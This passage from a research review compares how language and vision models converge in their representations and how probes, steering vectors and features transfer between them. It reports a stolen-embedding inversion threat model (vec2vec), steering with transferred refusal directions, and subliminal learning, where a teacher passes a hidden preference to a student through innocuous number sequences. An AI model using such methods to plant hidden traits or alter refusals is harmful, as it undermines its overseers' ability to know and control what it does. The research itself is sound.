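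Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the score for the real pairs of images and captions, including the choice of the best layers.
2. Shuffle the pairs so that the captions no longer belong to their images, and repeat the whole calculation, again choosing the best layers.
3. Do this many times, and take as the threshold $\tau$ a score that only about 5 percent of the results exceed.
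4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a small model might score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one 0.52 with a threshold of 0.40. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the apparent gain came from size. In the example with five words, shuffling gives an average of 0.25 for both scores. The neighbour score of 1 is far above that average, but the CKA of 0.18 is below it.

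The researchers applied the test to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for another measure of overall geometry fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Distances within a neighbourhood didn't agree either, so the models are becoming more alike only in which inputs they represent as close together.

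Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because models with the same distances must also have the same neighbours, but can share neighbours without sharing distances. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so their result shows a lack of good evidence for global convergence rather than evidence against it.

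### A common list of attributes

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation of why neighbours might agree when distances don't. They assume that each input $x$ has a small set of attributes, which is the same for every model, and that a model represents $x$ approximately as

$$f(x)=A\,\big(z(x)\odot m(x)\big)+\text{noise}.$$

Here $z(x)$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which attributes $x$ has, $m(x)$ lists the weight this model gives to each attribute, and each column of $A$ is the model's direction for one attribute. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Two inputs that share many attributes are then close in every good model, but how close depends on the weights, which differ from model to model.

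To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on many models. Vision and language models often arranged inputs more similarly when the comparison used SAE features instead of the original vectors. Language models and text-embedding models also matched better on common words than on rare ones, which fits the idea that limited training data add noise.

This proposal comes closer than the others here to a vocabulary common to all models, but it has no grammar, since $z(x)$ is an unordered list. The test also compares patterns of similarity, so it doesn't show that a particular feature in one model has a counterpart in another.

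### Is the agreement only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison between neighbours and CKA changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a score that is global but ignores distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

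In the five-word example, the links in model A are cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus and bus–rain. In model B they are cat–dog, dog–rain, car–bus and bus–rain. Three of the four links match, so the score is 0.75.

For vision and language models, the calibrated tree score generally rose with capability, as the neighbour score did. When You and colleagues also required shared links to have similar lengths, agreement weakened at both the local and global scales. They conclude that models converge on relations between inputs at both scales, but much less on distances. Their length requirement was severe, though, because at the setting they call moderate, a 10 percent difference between two lengths reduces a link's contribution to less than a thousandth of its full value.

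*From Plato to Aristotle*, an October 2026 reply by Shi, Han and colleagues, questions how much the tree score reflects global structure. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, all three shared links are of this kind, and the models disagree about the one link that joins the animals to the rest. Across 136 pairs of real vision and language models, about 88 percent of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. In nearly all pairs, the models agreed on the remaining links more than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

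### What calibration can remove

Shi and colleagues also dispute that global convergence has disappeared. The chance level of CKA at a layer depends on how many directions the vectors actually spread over, which varies between layers. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that matched best in the real data, so the test may subtract a threshold set by one pair of layers from the score of another pair.

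They measured how CKA with vision models correlates with language-model size in four families, taking the best layers each time:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the score grew faster than the threshold, but disappeared or reversed in the other three model families. When the researchers instead chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four.

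This weakens the case against global convergence but doesn't make a strong case for it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best one also reversed the trend in LLaMA-1, contrary to the researchers' prediction, so the order of the steps can't be the whole explanation. The results also depended on how the vectors were normalized. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, one common method gave positive trends for both CKA and the neighbour measure, and another gave strongly negative ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the question remains open.

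The neighbour trend also involves small overlaps. When Shi and colleagues compared each image's ten nearest neighbours, vision and language models typically shared 9.1 percent of them among 256 images and 0.85 percent among 16,384. Both figures are above the 3.9 and 0.06 percent expected by chance. Koepke and colleagues had found a similar drop in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer together than the ten nearest of 256, so the larger test requires finer distinctions. Even so, for most images, the two kinds of model disagree about nearly all of the closest neighbours.

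### Agreement without shared reasoning

A language has to be used, and two models could arrange their inputs alike but go on to do different things with them. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's hidden states at the last token of the problem and calculated the average CKA between pairs of models:

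| What they compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before a probe can tell whether the answer will be right | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |

The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed, whereas we might expect them to agree most where they are right if they were converging on reality. Mathematics was the exception, with a similarity of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, perhaps because there are fewer ways to do a sum correctly. The drop in similarity in the later layers is consistent with findings from single models, whose last states depend on the tokens they are about to write. It would occur whether the models reasoned differently or reasoned alike but prepared their answers in different forms.

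Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict from one model's states whether its answer would be right, then applied it to other models. The probe was correct 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probe used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers. They conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. But a model can solve a problem without representing whether it will succeed, so this is weak evidence about whether models share the reasoning itself.

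The most surprising result is that untrained models, whose weights are random, were more similar to each other than trained models were. Their average CKA was 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. None of these figures is calibrated, and chance could account for part of the CKA because the vectors contain thousands of numbers and there were only 800 problems. But chance can't account for the same pattern in the neighbour scores. Untrained models shared 59.2 percent of their five nearest neighbours and trained models shared 43.5 percent, while chance would give 0.6 percent.

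This is probably because all the models are given the same text. An untrained transformer mixes the vectors of the input tokens using random weights, but whatever those weights are, it still produces similar representations for two problems with the same format and many of the same words. So a high score doesn't prove that models have learned the same thing. Shuffling doesn't rule out this kind of agreement, because it destroys similarities in wording as well as in meaning.

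Training may replace a similarity in wording with a smaller but more interesting similarity in meaning, which would lower the total score. So the result doesn't show that training makes models understand the world differently, although Usama and Chang read it as evidence that learning drives them apart. The average for trained models may also hide large differences between layers. The paper reports a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers, higher than for the untrained models, and of zero for the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. A better test would use texts with the same meaning but different words.

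### Models that share no language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, did this with models that were each trained on text in a single language. Their main experiments used nine models from Goldfish, a family of small transformers. The models have different vocabularies and training texts, and English makes up at most 0.1 percent of the training data for any of the other languages.

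The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its own language and averaged its states over each sentence. Across the 36 pairs of languages, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the translations. It was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64). CKA was only 0.38 for individual words matched across translations, compared with 0.03 after shuffling, so the models' representations of whole sentences are more similar than their representations of individual words.

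Much of the agreement probably comes from learning, since it grew steadily as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. But some of it could come from translations having similar length or punctuation, which even an untrained model might pick up. Five larger models from separate research groups, each with about a billion parameters, had an average CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling.

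Zhou and colleagues then looked for a map from one model's states to another's. They allowed only a rotation or reflection, which keeps all distances and angles within the source model as they are:

$$W^\star=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2.$$

The rotation $W$ was fitted on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested on about 1,000 others. With the rotation, the nearest state in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without it. Maps that could also stretch the space brought states closer to their targets on average, but the nearest state belonged to the correct translation less often, about 81 percent of the time.

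This is evidence that the distances between points match across models, as well as which points are neighbours, because a rotation doesn't change distances. It doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who studied whether vision and language models become more alike as they get larger. The Goldfish models share a design and a kind of data, which should make agreement more likely.

To test whether a model can use the rotated states, the researchers ran the English model on prompts such as "The capital of France is" and saved its states at "France". They rotated these states and used them to replace the German model's states at another country's name. They counted a success if this made the German word for Paris more probable. Across five target languages, the success rate was 66 to 85 percent, compared with 76 to 98 percent when the states came from the target model itself and about 50 percent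 for random vectors. Unrotated states did worse than random vectors.

The paper describes these successes as flipping the prediction to the new capital, but its score counts any rise in the new capital's probability, so the model's answer may not have changed. The researchers also chose the starting layer for each language partly by where the rotation worked best. Even so, they fitted the rotation on whole sentences, and it still worked on single words in a task they had not fitted it for. That is hard to explain unless the two models represent countries in partly compatible ways.

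The experiment also bears on whether concepts come from a shared world or from shared text. A model trained only on German can't learn to match German with English from parallel passages, but translations and shared news reports may still make the German and English texts more alike than describing the same world would.

These models encode whole sentences in nearly the same way, apart from a rotation. But aligning their spaces as a whole doesn't show that the two models divide them into the same units.

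### What the states are about

None of these scores can establish what the shared states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases this objection on a puzzle from Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who proposed the language of thought hypothesis. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the horse causes a mistake. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if it means that, there was no mistake. Correlation alone can't settle which one the state means.

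Comparing two models doesn't show what their states represent. If both have a state that responds to dogs and to badly lit horses, they agree perfectly, but it's still unclear whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". More data from the same world might only make both models better at responding to the same mixture. Landau and Keren see the inflated scores that Gröger and colleagues found as a practical form of this problem. The two problems are different, though, because even a perfectly calibrated score wouldn't show what the state represents.

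One influential answer is that a state means "dog" if its function is to help the system deal with dogs, so the state fails at its function when it responds to a horse. Older versions of this theory held that functions come from evolution, but language models didn't evolve. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from learning as well, if the state reliably contributes to success. Landau and Keren therefore ask for different evidence: which parts of a model carry the content, how they contribute to its successes and failures, and how later parts of the model use them.

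Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence in terms of the probabilities of events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that probabilities are not themselves a representation, so models can't converge on them in the way that they converge on each other. Many different systems of vectors could contain the same information about those probabilities, and Huh and colleagues don't specify which one the models are approaching.

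A defender can drop the claim about reality and say only that models trained on similar data develop similar useful structures. Landau and Keren accept that the evidence is compatible with this weaker claim. The weaker claim would be enough for a common code but not for a common language, because the words of a language have meanings.

The experiment with capitals provides some of the evidence they ask for, since the German model used the English state to answer a question. This narrows down what the state represents, but it could still mean France, the word "France", or whatever has Paris as its capital, because the prompt about capitals would have the same answer in each case. Questions about the country's rivers, its neighbours or the spelling of its name would help distinguish these meanings.

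## What can be carried from one model to another

In the experiment with capitals, a German model could use states from an English one, which is better evidence for a common code than a high similarity score. The same test works for other things that researchers find inside a model, such as probes, steering vectors and SAE features. Does what works in one model also work in another? That depends on how much help the transfer gets, and there are four grades:

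1. *Nothing.* The second model's vectors match the first one's as they are.
2. *A rotation.* Researchers may turn or reflect the first model's space, but not stretch it.
3. *A learned map.* They run the same texts through both models and fit a map that may also stretch the space in some directions.
4. *Retraining.* What they carry over is only a starting point for further training in the second model.

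A transfer is stronger evidence for a common code the less help it needs, because a flexible map can make up for differences between the models.

Learned maps are an old idea. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013), the vectors for the English words "one" to "five" had much the same arrangement as those for Spanish "uno" to "cinco". From pairs of words with vectors $x_i$ and $z_i$, the method finds the matrix that solves

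$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert W x_i - z_i\rVert^2,$$

and translates a new word by finding the Spanish vector nearest to $Wx$. Recent work on language models often uses the same formula on hidden states, with a penalty on large entries in $W$. This version is called ridge regression.

### vec2vec and translation without pairs

These maps need paired examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned such a map without them for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can search by meaning. They imagine someone who has stolen a database of these vectors but has neither the texts nor the model that produced them. Their method, vec2vec, translates the stolen vectors into the space of a known model. It learns from each model's vectors for about a million passages, and the two sets of passages don't overlap.

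For each pair of models, vec2vec trains a network that sends both kinds of vector into a shared space, and from there into either model's own space. With $F_1$ for the translation from the first model to the second and $F_2$ for the way back, training has four objectives:

- *Realism.* A second network tries to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make that impossible.
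- *Reconstruction.* A vector that goes into the shared space and straight back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- *Cycle consistency.* A vector that goes to the other model and back should also return unchanged, so $F_2(F_1(x)) \approx x$.
- *Preserved geometry.* Similarities between translated vectors should fit those in the target space.

A translator could turn every text about cats into one about cars, and back again, without breaking the second or third rule. The geometry rule makes such swaps harder. When Jha and colleagues removed it for one pair of models, the share of texts that vec2vec matched correctly fell from 91 percent to almost zero.

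In the main test, vec2vec translated a vector, and the researchers checked whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the target space came from the same text. They tested five models in both directions. Between models built on different base networks, the nearest vector was right 82 to 100 percent of the time with translation and almost never without it. Three of the five models are built on BERT, an early language model from Google. Among those three, the nearest vector was right at least 99 percent of the time without translation, so they belong in the first grade.

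The paper also reports cosine similarities of up to 0.92 in its results and 0.96 in its introduction, but these are a poor measure of translation quality. For one pair of models, a simpler method matched vec2vec's similarity of 0.83 but almost never found the right text. This is probably because all the vectors of one model have a large component in common, as Dar (2025) points out in *mini-vec2vec*.

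The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, and they did worse on unfamiliar material. When they translated medical records between models with different base networks, they found the right match only 1 to 60 percent of the time. With CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, the figure ranged from almost zero to 72 percent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

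Dar repeated the main experiment with a much simpler method. Suppose one model's vectors form clusters for cats, dogs and cars, with these similarities:

| Model A | | Model B | |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats–dogs | 0.8 | Q–R | 0.8 |
| dogs–cars | 0.3 | P–R | 0.3 |
| cats–cars | 0.1 | P–Q | 0.1 |

The clusters in model B have no labels, but R must be dogs, because only dogs have similarities of 0.8 and 0.3. Then Q is cats and P is cars. If all three similarities were equal, no method could tell the clusters apart.

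Dar matched 20 or 30 clusters in this way, repeated the matching 30 times, and used the clusters as landmarks to guess which texts correspond. He then fitted a rotation to these guesses and refined it. The final map is an average of several rotations, so it is only nearly a rotation. It found the right text 96 to 100 percent of the time. The method took less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. For one pair of models, it occasionally produced a worse map that was right about 90 percent of the time.

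The replication therefore moves this kind of transfer close to the second grade, at least for familiar text. Dar fitted and tested the rotation on the same collection of questions, so we don't know whether it would also hold for medical records.

Jha and colleagues describe the shared space as a "universal language of text encoders". But vec2vec learns a new shared space for each pair of models, and the experiments don't show that these spaces agree with each other. Embedding models are also an easy case, because they give each text a single vector and are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. A chat model's hidden state has to help predict the next token as well as represent meaning. And since the test only requires the right text to be the nearest match, a vector could pass it without recording who did what to whom.

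### Refusal, correctness and sentiment

The largest test on chat models so far covers 110 ordered pairs of models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used ridge regression to carry three tools from one model to another. The first is a refusal direction, which is the average state for harmful requests minus the average state for harmless ones. Adding it to a model's states makes the model refuse harmless requests. The second is a correctness direction, which scores possible answers to a question, and the third is a sentiment probe, which detects whether a review is positive.

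They compared each carried tool with the target model's own:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0},$$

where $E$ is the effect of the tool and $E_0$ the result without it. If a model's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 80 percent and the carried one raises them to 40, the recovery $R$ is 50 percent. It depended heavily on the texts used to fit the map:

| Texts for the map | Refusal | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Correctness, ARC |
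|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 2% | 15% | −66% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts of the tool's own kind | 102% | 98% | 88% |

TruthfulQA questions cover popular misconceptions, and ARC questions cover science. A negative figure means that the model did worse with the carried direction than without it. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent of the refusal effect.

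Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences to *coverage*. A map can't learn where to send a direction if its training texts never vary along that direction. Suppose a tool is the vector (3, 4), and the texts vary a lot along the first axis and not at all along the second. The map preserves only (3, 0). Its coverage score is the length of the preserved part divided by the full length, here 3/5 = 0.6. Across more than 16,000 runs, this score tracked how well the tools worked. Coverage also explains why the map trained on ordinary questions carried so little on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction applies to questions with an answer attached, and the map was trained only on questions without answers.

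The 54 percent is better evidence for a common code than the 102 percent for refusal, because nothing in the map's data was chosen for refusal when it reached 54 percent. To reach 102 percent, the researchers added unlabeled harmful and harmless prompts to that data. If both models separate the two kinds of prompt at all, the map will learn to send each group to the other model's version of that group, and the refusal direction is just the difference between the groups.

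Smaller studies had mixed results. Armstrong and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Syed in which a misalignment direction from another model changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal with 20 ordered pairs, in which translated directions succeeded 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the target's own directions and 65.7 percent for the baseline. The last two rates are so close that this measure could hardly have shown a difference.

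### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers, but they need different maps. A steering vector $\delta_A$ is a change to the state, so the map from model A to model B carries it forward. A probe $w_A$ gives a score to a state. To use it in B, one translates B's state back into A's space and scores it there, which amounts to

$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top\, w_A.$$

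In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) carried probes and steering vectors between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using maps fitted on neutral Wikipedia text. For truthfulness and sentiment, carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the paper's preset criteria.

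Part of the gap may come from the scale, since a near-perfect probe has little room to show a loss. On a scale that corrects for this, probes still did better in 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted texts about the two concepts less well than neutral text. Still, the results suggest that models are more alike in which texts they represent as positive than in how a push towards "positive" affects them.

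Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation is enough to carry steering directions from one model to another. They used the directions of the Jacobian lens, which has one for each word a model can write. Steering with these directions has side effects on other words. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words. They then compared the side effects of the carried directions on about 2,500 words with those of the target model's own directions. Across 56 pairs of models from different families, the correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers, which is 92 percent of the 0.85 reached by a learned linear map.

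However, a learned map between the models' unembeddings alone gave 0.68, so much of the agreement comes from how the models arrange their output words. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) had used a map fitted only on unembeddings to carry steering vectors from small Llama 3 models to a larger one. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steers larger models with vectors from smaller ones, but fits its map on hidden states.

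Murphy and Brostow's rotation worked less well when it carried directions between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. The effect had the right sign for every pair, but was only 20 to 23 percent as strong as with the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of the effect was shared by related categories, so the rotation conveyed something closer to "a kind of dog" than to a particular breed.

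### Features and joint dictionaries

A whole SAE dictionary is harder to carry over. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family and used them to transfer SAEs. As a first check, they ran GPT-2 small up to its middle layers, mapped its states into GPT-2 medium, and ran the remaining layers of the larger model. The prediction error was 3.08, about the same as for GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than for GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). The larger model could therefore use the smaller model's states, but it couldn't make up for the information they lacked.

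The researchers then sorted features by rewriting sentences to change their content but keep their structure, for example by replacing a list of fruit with a list of pets. They classed features that stayed active as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly, perhaps because larger models have room for more specific concepts. Steering vectors for the output language also transferred well between the two Gemma 2 models for some languages and poorly for others.

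The carried SAEs were clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, so they belong in the fourth grade. When trained further, they reached about 90 percent of explained variance with 30 to 50 percent less computation than SAEs trained from a random start. This suggests that many features were already roughly in the right place, but the models in each pair shared a design and training data.

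Another approach is to train one dictionary on two models at once. In a *crosscoder*, each feature has one activation but two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which it adds to the reconstructions of the two models' states. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) sorts features by the relative length of these directions:

$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

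A feature with lengths 2 and 2 scores 0.5 and counts as shared, while one with lengths 3 and 0 scores 1 and belongs to model A alone. The paper points out that ordinary crosscoders are biased toward shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' states lowers the training error twice.

The bias matters most for models that differ a lot. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features and 910 found only in the mixture model. Some of the shared features had exactly opposite directions in the two models. This doesn't prove that the features mean different things, because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates. But the paper concludes that the standard method overestimates what such models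 share. Even a correct count would measure only which features activate together. When researchers swapped features between languages in one model, features that activated together weren't always interchangeable.

### A preference that passes through numbers

Subliminal learning is a kind of transfer that works best between copies of one model. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes became obsessed with cats too. This worked with several OpenAI models and with Qwen2.5-7B, but generally not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

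Cloud and colleagues explain this with the gradient, the direction in which training changes a model's weights. A simplified version of the argument assumes small changes and a student that copies the teacher's exact outputs. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning to love cats moves the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the table of how sensitive the output for a number prompt is to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One training step of size $\eta$ towards that output moves the student by

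$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the prompt is about.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the second controls its preference for cats. The teacher has moved by (1, 1), and its output for numbers has sensitivities (2, 1), so that output has risen by 3. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student moves by 0.1 × 3 × (2, 1) = (0.6, 0.3), which increases its preference for cats. In an unrelated model with sensitivities (2, −1), training on the same rise of 3 moves the weights by (0.6, −0.3), which decreases that preference. The guarantee covers only the overall direction, so a particular trait can still fail to transfer between identical models.

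Later experiments mostly suggest that the base model matters. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that had learned to count letters passed some of this skill to a student with the same base model. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, reached 9.5 percent accuracy, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. It could learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9 percent. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a strong preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers and a Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.

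That small effect in Llama shows that a common starting model isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted how many students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
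|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares was well above chance. The gradient argument strictly covers only the first row, because in the others pretraining had already given the two models different weights before the teacher acquired its preference.

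The numbers themselves may carry some of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only their overall frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of the same model remained in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. If web text mentions certain numbers near certain animals, separate models could learn the same association. The weak transfer between them would then come from ordinary shared knowledge, though nobody has shown this yet.

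The LoRA in the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* is a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the weights. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a common code predicts only some of this

| What passes between models | Between which models | What it needs |
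|---|---|---|
| Which texts are similar | Embedding models | Nothing for the same base network, otherwise nearly a rotation |
| Relations between output words | Language model families | A rotation, with some loss |
| Sentiment, truthfulness, refusal | Language model families | A learned map, with losses that depend on its data |
| Structural features | Sizes within a family | A learned map |
| Specific semantic features | Sizes within a family | A learned map, which often fails |
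| A preference hidden in numbers | Copies of one model | Only training on the numbers |
| The same preference | Unrelated models | Usually fails or has a small effect |

If all models had one code, "positive review" would have a counterpart in each of them, and a map fitted on other texts could find it. The first rows fit that prediction, but they also fit a weaker one, that models trained on similar text learn to make similar distinctions, each with its own code. The two predictions differ on specific concepts, which should transfer as well as sentiment does if the code is universal.

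The hidden preference is different because "845, 778, 982" has no meaning related to cats. If the numbers were written in a code shared by every model, the Llama student should have learned from them about as well as the Qwen student. The signal seems to depend instead on how one set of weights connects a preference for animals with a choice of digits. A universal code for meanings gives no reason to expect that connection, so it doesn't explain why some students learn the preference and others don't.

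This doesn't refute a common code, since a model could share a concept of cats with other models and still have side effects of its own. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this possibility. In its account, the student learns a steering direction from the teacher, and model-specific parts of that direction affect the numbers. Directions from Qwen and OLMo each helped predict text from their own model more reliably than text from the other.

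Researchers could test the division by using a learned map to carry a cat direction from Qwen into Llama. If Llama then wrote about cats, the concept would have transferred. Next, they could have the steered Llama generate numbers and train two students on them, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. If only the Llama student developed a preference for cats, the side effect would have come from Llama's own weights, even though the concept came from Qwen.
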